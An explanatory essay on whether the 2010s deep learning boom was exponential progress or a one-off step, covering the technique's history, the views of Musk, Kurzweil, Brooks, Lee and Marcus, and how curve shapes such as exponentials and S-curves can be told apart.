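# Was the 2010s deep learning boom exponential progress or a one-off step?

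## What happened in AI between 2012 and 2018?

The deep learning boom was a period of fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that began around 2012. Deep learning is machine learning using neural networks with many layers, whose internal settings are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Programs built on this one technique overtook older methods at recognising images and speech, and within a few years they were translating text and beating professional players at the board game Go. The main ideas of deep learning dated from the 1980s and 1990s, but most of the field ignored them in the years around 2000. Observers still disagree about what kind of progress the boom was.

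### Neural networks, training and depth

A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones. Each small function, called a unit or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. In most networks of the boom years, the rule changed negative sums to zero and left positive ones alone. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the period, describes a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights determine which answer the network gives for each picture. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, three of the main developers of the technique, wrote in a 2015 review that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights.

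Training is the search for good weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. A training program feeds the network a small batch of examples with known answers, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and moves on to the next batch, until the error stops falling. Researchers then test the network on examples outside the training set, because a network can score well on training examples by memorising them.

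A deep network has many layers of units, each taking its inputs from the layer before. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer of an image network typically responds to edges, the second to particular arrangements of edges, and the third to combinations that match parts of familiar objects. The network learns these features without people designing them. In older image-recognition systems, experts wrote procedures by hand to pick out useful features of a picture, and a simple learning method sorted the results.

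Some such intermediate step is necessary because, as LeCun and colleagues explain, two photographs of Samoyeds (a white breed of dog) in different poses can differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a Samoyed and one of a white wolf in the same pose. A simple classifier that works on raw pixels therefore cannot tell the two animals apart. The intermediate step has to discard the pose and keep the small differences that matter, and a deep network learns to do this during training. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), adds that all the layers learn jointly, whereas engineers used to tune the parts of a system one at a time.

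### The long preparation, 1986 to 2011

Training many layers at once is harder than training one. A weight in the middle of the network affects the error only through the layers after it, and in the 1960s no one had an efficient way to calculate that effect. Several groups independently found a solution, backpropagation, before *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it popular. The paper presented backpropagation as a way to reduce the difference between a network's actual and desired output.

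Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule from calculus. Suppose a tiny increase in some weight raises a unit's output by twice as much, and a tiny increase in this output raises the final error by three times as much. The error then rises by six times the change in the weight, so the weight should go down. The procedure carries these products back layer by layer, so one backward pass gives the right adjustment for every weight in the network.

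Two older neural network designs were widely used during the boom. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs applied backpropagation to the convolutional network, a design for images. It uses the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place, and it needs far fewer weights than it otherwise would. By the mid-1990s, banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design for sequences such as speech or text, which reads one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items.

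According to Zhang and colleagues, neural network research made little progress from around 1995 to 2005 because computing power was scarce and datasets were small; a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits counted as huge. Rival methods did not need weeks of training, often gave better results, and came with mathematical guarantees. LeCun and colleagues add that researchers commonly thought training would get stuck at poor settings of the weights that no small change could improve. In large networks this rarely turned out to be a problem.

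As a student in 1990, Jeff Dean, later head of AI research at Google, tried to train a neural network on sixty-four processors instead of one. He recalls in his 2021 essay *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that he was convinced this would open up more interesting problems, but he later estimated that the field needed about a million times the computing power of 1990.

Part of the missing computing power came from graphics processors, or GPUs, chips originally built to draw the pictures in computer games. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that can do almost anything. A GPU has hundreds of weak ones working side by side, as Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, and others explain. This suits neural networks because training consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. *Dive into Deep Learning*'s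 chapter *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* roughly calculates the advantage. The power a core draws grows with about the square of its speed, so the electricity for one fast core can run sixteen cores at a quarter of the speed. Together they do four times as much work, provided that the job splits into sixteen parts.

Researchers had tried GPUs on neural networks by 2004, but the practice became common only after Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, announced software in 2006 that let people program the chips for purposes other than graphics. Dean's essay reports that in 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues showed that a GPU could run some learning methods up to 72.6 times as fast as the best version for an ordinary processor. LeCun and colleagues describe networks training 10 or 20 times faster, and Understanding AI describes speedups of hundreds of times. These figures come from different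 networks and different comparisons, so they don't show a trend. Even a tenfold speedup, though, cuts a training run from several months to a week or two. In the few years after 2009, networks trained on GPUs began to win computer-vision contests.

Over the same years, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, assembled the data. She set out in 2007 to collect labelled pictures of practically every kind of object that people encounter. According to Understanding AI, she and her student Jia Deng estimated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did it in two years. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, came out in 2009 with 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories, but got little attention. To attract interest, Li started a yearly competition in 2010 on a smaller set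 of 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories.

That competition became the best-known benchmark of the period. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as a contest scored on test data that competitors ideally never see, so that the score reflects how a system handles new cases. It adds that researchers still disagree about how well such scores carry over to messier real-world data.

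Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A faster chip finishes these operations sooner but doesn't change their number. A bigger network needs more operations for each example, and training on more examples multiplies the total, which is why training compute could grow so quickly once researchers had both the chips and the data.

### The boom, year by year

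By 2012 the ingredients were in place, and the results that made deep learning famous came within about six years.

- 2012, images: AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin.
- 2012, speech: deep networks that matched short slices of sound to fragments of speech, which had first set records in 2009, were by now turning speech into text on Android phones, as LeCun and colleagues report.
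- 2013 to 2015, video games: the deep Q-network, from the London company DeepMind, learned by trial and error to play Atari games from the picture on the screen, and beat human players at many of them.
- 2014, translation: Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues built a translation network that could look back at any part of the original sentence while it produced the new one, where earlier networks had to squeeze the whole sentence into one fixed-size set of numbers.
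- 2016, Go: DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.
- 2017, Go again: AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, with no record of human games to study, and surpassed the earlier AlphaGo.
- 2017, language: the Transformer, a new network design from Google, translated text using only the looking-back mechanism of 2014, which researchers call attention, and so could process all the words of a training sentence in parallel.
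- 2018, language again: BERT, a Transformer from Google, learned from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in missing words, and researchers could then adapt it to other language tasks with a little extra training.

AlexNet, which came at the start of the boom, was mostly an old idea run on a computer that was finally fast enough. Understanding AI describes its design as little different from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it was much larger. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. The textbook chapter on AlexNet agrees that the designs are very similar but also lists things LeCun's network lacked. AlexNet's units used the simpler rule described above, which kept the training signal from fading as it often did with the older, S-shaped rule. Its makers also randomly switched off units during training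 to discourage memorising, and created extra examples by flipping, cropping and recolouring the pictures. None of these tricks is deep in itself, but size alone may not have been enough for AlexNet to succeed.

The explanation that the boom came from applying more resources to decades-old methods fits the end of the period less well. Attention was new in 2014 and the Transformer in 2017, and Zhang and colleagues name both among the ideas that carried the field beyond those methods. The boom therefore came partly from old ideas that succeeded late and partly from new ones, and people can differ widely on how much weight to give each.

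The way deep learning spread makes it harder to tell whether progress was exponential or a one-off step. Leech and colleagues describe machine learning in 2012 as separate communities for vision, language, speech and so on, mostly with their own methods and conferences. Deep learning took over these fields one after another. A single invention that reaches different fields in different years will produce a long string of records, which can look to outsiders a lot like accelerating progress.

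If the boom was a one-off step in one technique, each field could get one large gain from deep learning, and progress would then return to roughly its earlier pace. If it was a sustained acceleration, new methods and larger systems would keep bringing gains, and progress would stay faster than before. Both readings can fit the same six years of results, but under the first we should expect a slowdown after 2018, and under the second, continued progress at the new pace or faster.

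## Who called the progress exponential, who called it a single step, and why?

Both sides made their main arguments during the boom or before it, without knowing what would happen after 2018. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected exponential growth. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the psychologist Gary Marcus thought that people were reading too much into the success of one technique. The two camps disagreed less directly than it seems, because they were often measuring different things, and it is hard to tell what Musk was measuring.

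### Exponential growth in what?

In November 2014 Musk wrote in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, that AI was "growing at a pace close to exponential". He said that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had any idea how fast it was growing, and he saw a risk of something "seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site. According to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he had written it but had meant only to email it to Edge's founder, John Brockman.

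Musk made the claim in a private email, so judging it as an argument is a little unfair. But exponential progress means that some quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and Musk named no quantity. He also said that he did not mean narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task), which rules out most of what anyone could have measured in 2014, including error rates on ImageNet. Readers in the forum thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes* disagreed about whether DeepMind's own work was narrow. One said that it rested on ordinary machine learning. Another thought that DeepMind's programs already counted as general, given the range of problems they could learn to solve.

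A third reader in the thread asked how anybody measures the growth of knowledge. He doubted that counting papers or patents would work, and suggested alternatives such as the length of citation chains, the number of researchers in a field, or the size of the real-world phenomena that a program can model accurately. These measures could easily grow at different rates over the same years, and some might not grow exponentially.

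Musk gave no measure to support his claim, so it rests on his testimony. He had invested in DeepMind and may well have seen things that outsiders had not, which is some reason to take him seriously, but outsiders could not check the claim.

His dates also don't follow from exponential growth alone. Predicting a year requires the present level, the doubling time and the level at which the danger begins. Suppose a dangerous system would have to be a thousand times better, on some agreed scale, than the systems of 2014. Exponential growth would get there in about ten years if AI doubled every year, and in about thirty if it doubled every three years.

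### New techniques in place of exhausted ones

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) measured progress in computing by instructions per second per $1,000. He plotted this figure for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Because the doubling time was shrinking, growth was faster than exponential.

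Kurzweil's explanation is that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits. Each paradigm, his word for a method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve. It grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off as the method runs out of potential. Kurzweil gives the example of vacuum tubes, the glass switches inside early computers, which engineers made smaller and smaller until the approach was exhausted. Transistors then replaced them, followed by integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. He counted five paradigms, starting with the mechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. He expected the fifth, integrated circuits, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow.

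Kurzweil wrote this eleven years before AlexNet, and the chart is about computers rather than AI. But if his law also holds for AI, deep learning could level off and AI could still improve exponentially, as long as another technique replaced it in time.

Kurzweil backs the law with a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, dW/dt = kW, which gives exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers rise exponentially as well, which makes the growth faster still. The mathematics of the basic version is correct, but the exponential result is built into the assumption that each unit of computing power adds as much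 knowledge as the last. If knowledge gets harder to find as it accumulates, so that W grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of V, then W increases with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made roughly this objection in an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045, meaning technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier human history. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people would have to understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045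 would take a massive acceleration of science, but Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of what they called a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

Kurzweil replied within about a week. In the opening of his reply, reproduced in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He said he wrote the book to address objections such as that the brain is too complicated, or that software is "stuck in the mud" while hardware improves rapidly. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued instead that the brain's complexity need not be an obstacle, because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand.

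Deep learning makes Cannon's point stronger than it was in 2011, though for a different reason. Researchers built networks that could recognise a Samoyed without first working out how people do it. This was an attempt at Allen's option of building from scratch, and it got a long way on some tasks without a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake could still slow research into learning methods, just as it could slow brain science, but slow brain science is now a weaker reason to expect slow AI.

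A bigger problem with Kurzweil's case, at least as a case about AI, is that growth in computing power is not the same as growth in what people can do with it. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) accepts that chips might double in speed every two years, and so become a thousand times faster in twenty, but points out that computers might then do new kinds of work, or might do mostly the same things as before, very fast and at almost no cost. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come largely from copying the design of the brain, but he had no chart for software like the one for hardware. So even a perfect exponential in computing per dollar would not show that AI was improving exponentially.

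### "Exponentialism" and the iPod

Brooks (2017), a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, thought that many people were projecting exponential curves into the future without asking why they should continue. He called this mistake "exponentialism" and included it in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which he posted on his blog in September 2017. MIT Technology Review published an adapted version that October, and people including Wladawsky-Berger (2025) were still applying the list to AI forecasts years later.

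His example is the iPod, Apple's music player. In the early 2000s Brooks had to raise money for more than 90 research groups. He showed sponsors how much storage came in an iPod costing $400 or less, to impress them with the speed of change. The first five rows below are his data. The rest compare two projections for 2017 with what happened.

| Year | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 |
| 2003 | 20 |
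| 2004 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |
| 2017, if storage doubled every year after 2007 | about 160,000 |
| 2017, if it doubled every 15 months | about 41,000 |
| 2017, the top iPhone | 256 |

Brooks's figure of 160,000 gigabytes is a bit too high for the trend. Storage grew sixteenfold from 2002 to 2007, doubling every 15 months. At that pace, it would double eight times in the ten years to 2017, rather than ten, and reach about 41,000 gigabytes. His point still clearly holds, because the phone had only 1.6 times the storage of the 2007 iPod and cost much more than $400.

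Brooks had once made the same mistake in print. In *The Other Exponentials* (MIT Technology Review, 2004), he noted that a $400 iPod had gone from 10 to 20 gigabytes in about a year (he dates the 10-gigabyte model to 2003 there, not 2002). He extrapolated from that one doubling to twenty, writing that if capacity kept doubling every year, people would be carrying 20 million gigabytes in their pockets in twenty years.

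In his 2004 column, Brooks had already noted that the iPod could hold the average listener's entire music collection. In 2017 he explained the end of the trend the same way, saying that storage had become big enough for any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos, so there was no reason to pay for more. But in 2004 he had expected millions of books and eventually every film ever made to fill the extra space. He saw that one use was nearly satisfied, and guessed wrong about whether others would replace it. Anyone trying to predict when an AI trend will end faces the same difficulty.

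Brooks writes that deep learning's success was "an isolated event", "30 years in the making". He says that it caused a sudden increase in performance, and that many people took this to mean that performance would keep growing exponentially.

Brooks's iPod example refutes the general rule that a quantity which has doubled regularly will keep doubling. Past growth therefore doesn't justify predicting more of it unless there is also some reason to think its cause will continue. This is a fair reply to anyone who argued only from the curve, but a weaker one to Kurzweil, who expected individual curves to flatten and claimed to know why new ones would start.

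None of this means that AI progress was about to stop in 2017. The iPod shows that exponentials can end, but not that this one was ending. The next advance would not necessarily take thirty years either, because slow chips and small datasets held the method back for much of that time, and later ideas could use faster chips and larger datasets from the start. Whether an event is isolated also depends partly on what follows it, which nobody could know in 2017.

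Brooks says that there may be more isolated events in which work from the backwaters of AI research suddenly improves many applications. He denies only that a "law" fixes how often they come, and he thinks that people are probably underestimating AI's long-term prospects. His view is closer to Kurzweil's than the labels "single step" and "exponential" suggest. Both expect a technique to give a burst of progress and then run out. Kurzweil thinks that successors arrive reliably enough to make overall progress exponential, while Brooks thinks that nobody can say when they will arrive. If they happened to come every few years, progress would look much the same under either view.

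Computing technology was replaced four times in a century, which gives Kurzweil some support here. On his measure, speed per dollar, growth sped up, with the doubling time falling from three years to one. But Brooks says that growth in the number of components on a chip, the subject of Moore's Law, slowed over fifty years, with the doubling time rising from one year to more than two. Neither measure tracks how often AI researchers find a new technique.

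### Could AI stop for the reasons the iPod did?

Brooks says exponentials end when they hit a physical limit or when there is no longer an economic reason to continue. The second cause ended the iPod's growth, and it applies to AI one task at a time. Once a program transcribes speech without mistakes, progress on that task ends because nobody will pay for better transcription. But AI as a whole has no obvious equivalent of a full music library. A company with perfect transcripts may next want a program that summarises them or acts on them. Brooks reasoned the same way about films and books in the 2004 column, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Even so, the demand for work that people now do themselves is much larger than the demand for songs.

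The physical limit applies more directly, because deep learning runs on chips. Brooks wrote in 2017 that the components of silicon chips were getting so small that quantum effects were starting to dominate. If chips stopped improving, each arithmetic operation would stop getting cheaper. An end to Moore's Law would slow AI but not necessarily stop it, because laboratories could still buy more chips for as long as they could afford them, and researchers could still find methods that need fewer operations.

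So the causes that ended the iPod's growth give little reason to expect AI's growth to end early. It could still end for other reasons, such as the technique itself having little room left for improvement. Lee and Marcus both looked for the limit in the technique.

### One breakthrough, many applications

Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, gave the plainest version of the single-step view. At an event on 9 October 2018, he said that deep learning was the only breakthrough in AI's history and that headline successes, from cancer diagnosis to Go, were "mere applications" of it. Quartz reports that he told the audience not to expect a "renaissance age" of many discoveries.

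Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay published later that month, says AI had moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. In his view, deep learning and large datasets had lifted the field to "a new plateau", which companies and governments were now exploring. He compares this with the period in which people learned to use electricity for lighting, cooking and trains. He saw a slowdown in discoveries, but one that would leave room for a boom in uses. He thought narrow AI would bring a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, and faster.

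Lee's claim of a single breakthrough depends on what counts as one. If a breakthrough must move a whole field forward, one is a defensible count. If attention and the Transformer count separately, there had already been more by the time he spoke, but whether they count is largely a matter of taste, since both are designs for deep networks. Chess also fits badly on Lee's list of achievements built on the breakthrough, because a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, fifteen years before AlexNet.

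The low count is also little help in predicting future breakthroughs. Lee thought that general AI, with common sense and the ability to reason across subjects, would need dozens of big breakthroughs, when the field had managed one in 60 years. He did not extrapolate from that rate, at which even two dozen would take more than 1,400 years, and said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate. He was right not to extrapolate, because one event in 60 years is very weak evidence of a rate, and the number of researchers and their funding changed greatly over that time.

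In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten limits of the technique. Deep networks needed huge amounts of data, transferred little of what they learned to new situations, could not tell causes from correlations, and had trouble with the nested structure of sentences. They also made poor use of existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, and were easy to fool, and it was hard to see how they reached their answers.

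Most of these, he argues, go back to one weakness he had demonstrated in 1997 in small neural networks, which could fill in gaps between their training examples but not go beyond them. He trained the networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. They then handled some even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, they answered 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training examples had never required the last digit to be a 1. Adding more units or layers did not help.

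Marcus's newer evidence comes from other groups. Researchers at the company Vicarious made small changes to the Atari game Breakout, such as moving the paddle to a different height, and a DeepMind program that had learned the game failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about short passages of text, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when they inserted a distracting sentence into the passages. These results are good evidence that a program could score highly with only a shallow grasp of its task, so anyone who inferred human-like ability from the scores of 2017 was overestimating the progress made.

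Failures outside the training examples are not such good evidence of a wall, because a network will improve if its examples cover more of the world. Marcus himself says that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. How soon progress slows then depends on how fast data and computing can grow, and on how much of what people want lies far from any example. Marcus thought open-ended language was a hopeless case because the range of possible sentences is unlimited. That is a reason to think deep learning alone would not reach human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show how far short it would fall or how quickly it would reach that point.

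Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and hoped to see it combined with older, symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. So he, too, expected progress to resume with something new. But while Kurzweil assumed that success draws in resources and speeds up the next paradigm shift, Marcus worried that success could delay it. If most researchers kept pursuing easy gains from one kind of model, they could neglect the riskier work that leads to the next. And if deep learning disappointed investors after so much hype, funding could collapse, as it had in the 1970s after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

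The limits are also weak evidence of a slowdown because deep learning had the same weaknesses throughout the fastest years of the boom, and they did not stop it. Marcus had published much the same objections in *The New Yorker* in 2012, and he says in the 2018 paper that many of them still held, despite major advances in speech recognition, translation and board games. He presents this as a vindication, and it does partly vindicate what he said about the limits. But a forecast of slower progress needs evidence that the gains were already shrinking. The closest the paper comes is a remark by François Chollet, a Google researcher, quoted at the top, that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech in 2016 and 2017. Marcus gives no figures for this, though it can be checked against benchmark results.

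## How can exponential growth be told from a step or an S-curve?

Chollet's claim of diminishing returns and Musk's claim of exponential growth both describe the shape of a curve, and a few short formulas make such claims testable. In the table, y is the chosen measure of progress, t is time in years, and T is the year in which something changed.

| Shape | Formula | After the data end |
|---|---|---|
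| Exponential | y = A·e^(rt) | y keeps growing by the same factor each year |
| Step | y = a + bt before T; y = a + bt + J from T on | yearly gains return to b |
| Trend break | y = a + bt before T; y = a + bt + c(t − T) from T on | yearly gains stay at b + c |
| Logistic (S-curve) | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | gains shrink as y nears the ceiling L |

In the exponential formula, A is the starting level and r is the growth rate, so y doubles about every 0.69/r years. J is the size of the jump in a step, and c is the extra yearly gain after a trend break. For the logistic curve, k is the early growth rate and m is the year in which y reaches half the ceiling. The formulas for a step and a trend break assume that earlier progress followed a straight line. If it was exponential, the logarithm of y replaces y in these formulas, and the jump multiplies y by a fixed factor.

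### Jumps and faster trends often come together

Suppose a score rose by 2 points a year until 2012. If it then took a one-off step of 10 points and went back to gaining 2 points a year, by 2017 it would be 20 points above its level before the step. A trend break that doubled the yearly gain to 4 points would produce the same total. By 2022, the step would have added 30 points and the trend break 40. Year-by-year results could distinguish the two sooner, because the step adds 10 of its first 20 points at once. But if laboratories took several years to adopt the new technique, the jump would be spread over those years and look much like a faster trend.

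A new technique can also cause both a jump and faster growth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of them, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check, and the project chose its trends partly because people expected jumps in them. If the pattern is real, though, a jump in 2012 would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, which is hard to square with Brooks's description of an "isolated event".

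Two of her cases show that a burst of progress can be followed by further gains or by a long halt. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at about 30 kelvin. Related materials raised the record above 90 kelvin the next year and to about 125 by 1988, and it kept rising after that. In ancient Egypt, the record height for a building rose from 13 metres to 146.5 within about a hundred years, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. During either burst, an observer would have had good reason to think that a faster era had begun.

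The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which accelerates faster than any exponential. For deep learning, the earlier data often cover only a short period. The ImageNet competition, for example, had run for only two years when AlexNet won it.

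### Why early data fit both an exponential and an S-curve

Logistic growth follows the equation dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling. Verhulst devised it for populations in 1838, according to *New statistical RI index allow to better track the dynamics of COVID-19*. While y is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential (dy/dt = ky). The ceiling slows growth by the fraction y/L, so when y is 1% of L, growth is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling.

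The exponential that matches the start of the curve is L·e^(k(t − m)). It overshoots the logistic curve by a factor of 1 + e^(k(t − m)), which equals 1/(1 − y/L). This factor is about 1.11 when y is at a tenth of the ceiling, 2 at half and 10 at nine-tenths. Getting from a tenth to half takes just over three of the early doubling times. So if a measure starts out doubling every year, the exponential forecast goes from 11% too high, a gap that ordinary scatter in the results could hide, to double the actual value in about three years.

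In practice the two curves are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster fits the exponential to the available points, and any slowdown already in those points lowers the fitted growth rate. The table below follows an S-curve that starts out doubling every year and has a ceiling of 1,000. The last column shows the exponential that best fits years 0 to 4, extended to year 10.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential |
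|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 138 | 141 |
| 6 | 390 | 528 |
| 8 | 719 | 1,975 |
| 10 | 911 | 7,390 |

The exponential is within 2.5% of each of the first five values, but by year 10 it is eight times too high. The pattern of small differences would reveal the ceiling if the data were perfectly clean, but not if each value had an error of a few percent.

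Fitting an S-curve instead doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from data that contain very little information about it. In an example of logistic growth in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), observations from the early and middle years gave a good estimate of the growth rate and starting level, but left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure this kind of uncertainty. Their rule of thumb, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, applies to data that cover at least half of the curve's range, with each point accurate to better than 10%. By that halfway point, an exponential fitted to the early data already gives twice the actual value.

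Epidemiologists have had the same difficulty with real outbreaks. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilised only once the data extended slightly past the turning point, where growth begins to slow. According to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, early data may not be enough to determine the final size, and exponential models that ignore changes in people's behaviour can greatly overestimate it.

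### Seeing the ceiling too early

Experts also make the opposite mistake of repeatedly predicting a levelling-off that does not come. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to flatten, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. Alexander picked these cases because they were embarrassing, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

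Alexander's main example comes from AI. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models in METR's data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Alexander says the next model released had already departed from that curve.

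Ge and colleagues said that data alone could not rule out either shape, and that they were offering an alternative rather than a firm forecast. Their S-curve seemed to fit far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but the two curves were fitted differently. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% miss the same weight for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10% miss counts for far more on a three-hour horizon than on a three-minute one. They then compared the curves by the errors that their method had minimised and METR's had not, a comparison they acknowledge is unfair.

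When nobody understands a process, Alexander falls back on Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In 2018, this would have given the six-year-old boom a median of six more years and, on the distribution he uses, a 25% chance of ending within two. The rule would not settle the dispute well, because the answer depends on when the trend began. Counting from the 1986 backpropagation paper would have given a median of 32 more years.

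### The scale can decide the answer

Suppose a program that labels pictures cuts its error rate from 16% to 8% in one year and to 4% in the next. The same results look different on each of four reasonable scales.

| Measure | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 92% | 96% | slowing: 8 points, then 4 |
| Error rate | 16% | 8% | 4% | halves every year |
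| Pictures per mistake | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | doubles every year |
| Log-odds | 1.66 | 2.44 | 3.18 | almost a straight line |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Someone could cite the accuracy figures as proof of diminishing returns or the pictures per mistake as proof of exponential growth, and the arithmetic would be correct either way.

The right scale depends on what people want from the program. For sorting holiday photographs, the second improvement probably matters less than the first. But if a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it, small improvements matter a lot. Assuming independent mistakes, a program that gets each step right 84% of the time has an even chance of completing about 4 steps in a row. At 92% the number is about 8, and at 96% it is about 17. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues, who found that shrinking gains in single-step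 accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a language model can complete.

Accuracy also cannot pass 100%, so scores on every successful benchmark will eventually level off, whatever is happening to the technique. It can make steady progress look like a boom, too. If the log-odds rise by exactly one unit a year from −3, accuracy goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so the yearly gain triples and then falls back. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line in log-odds, so an S-curve in accuracy and steady progress in log-odds fit the same data equally well.

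A dispute about progress in Go may have come from the choice of scale. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, recalled in notes on a 2018 talk to British parliamentarians that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had given DeepMind's AlphaGo as a clear case of exponential growth. She objected that Ed Felten and Miles Brundage had both shown graphs on which progress in Go was linear, and predictable enough to say within a few months when programs would beat the best humans. These claims can both be true. On the Elo scale, a common way to rate players, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially.

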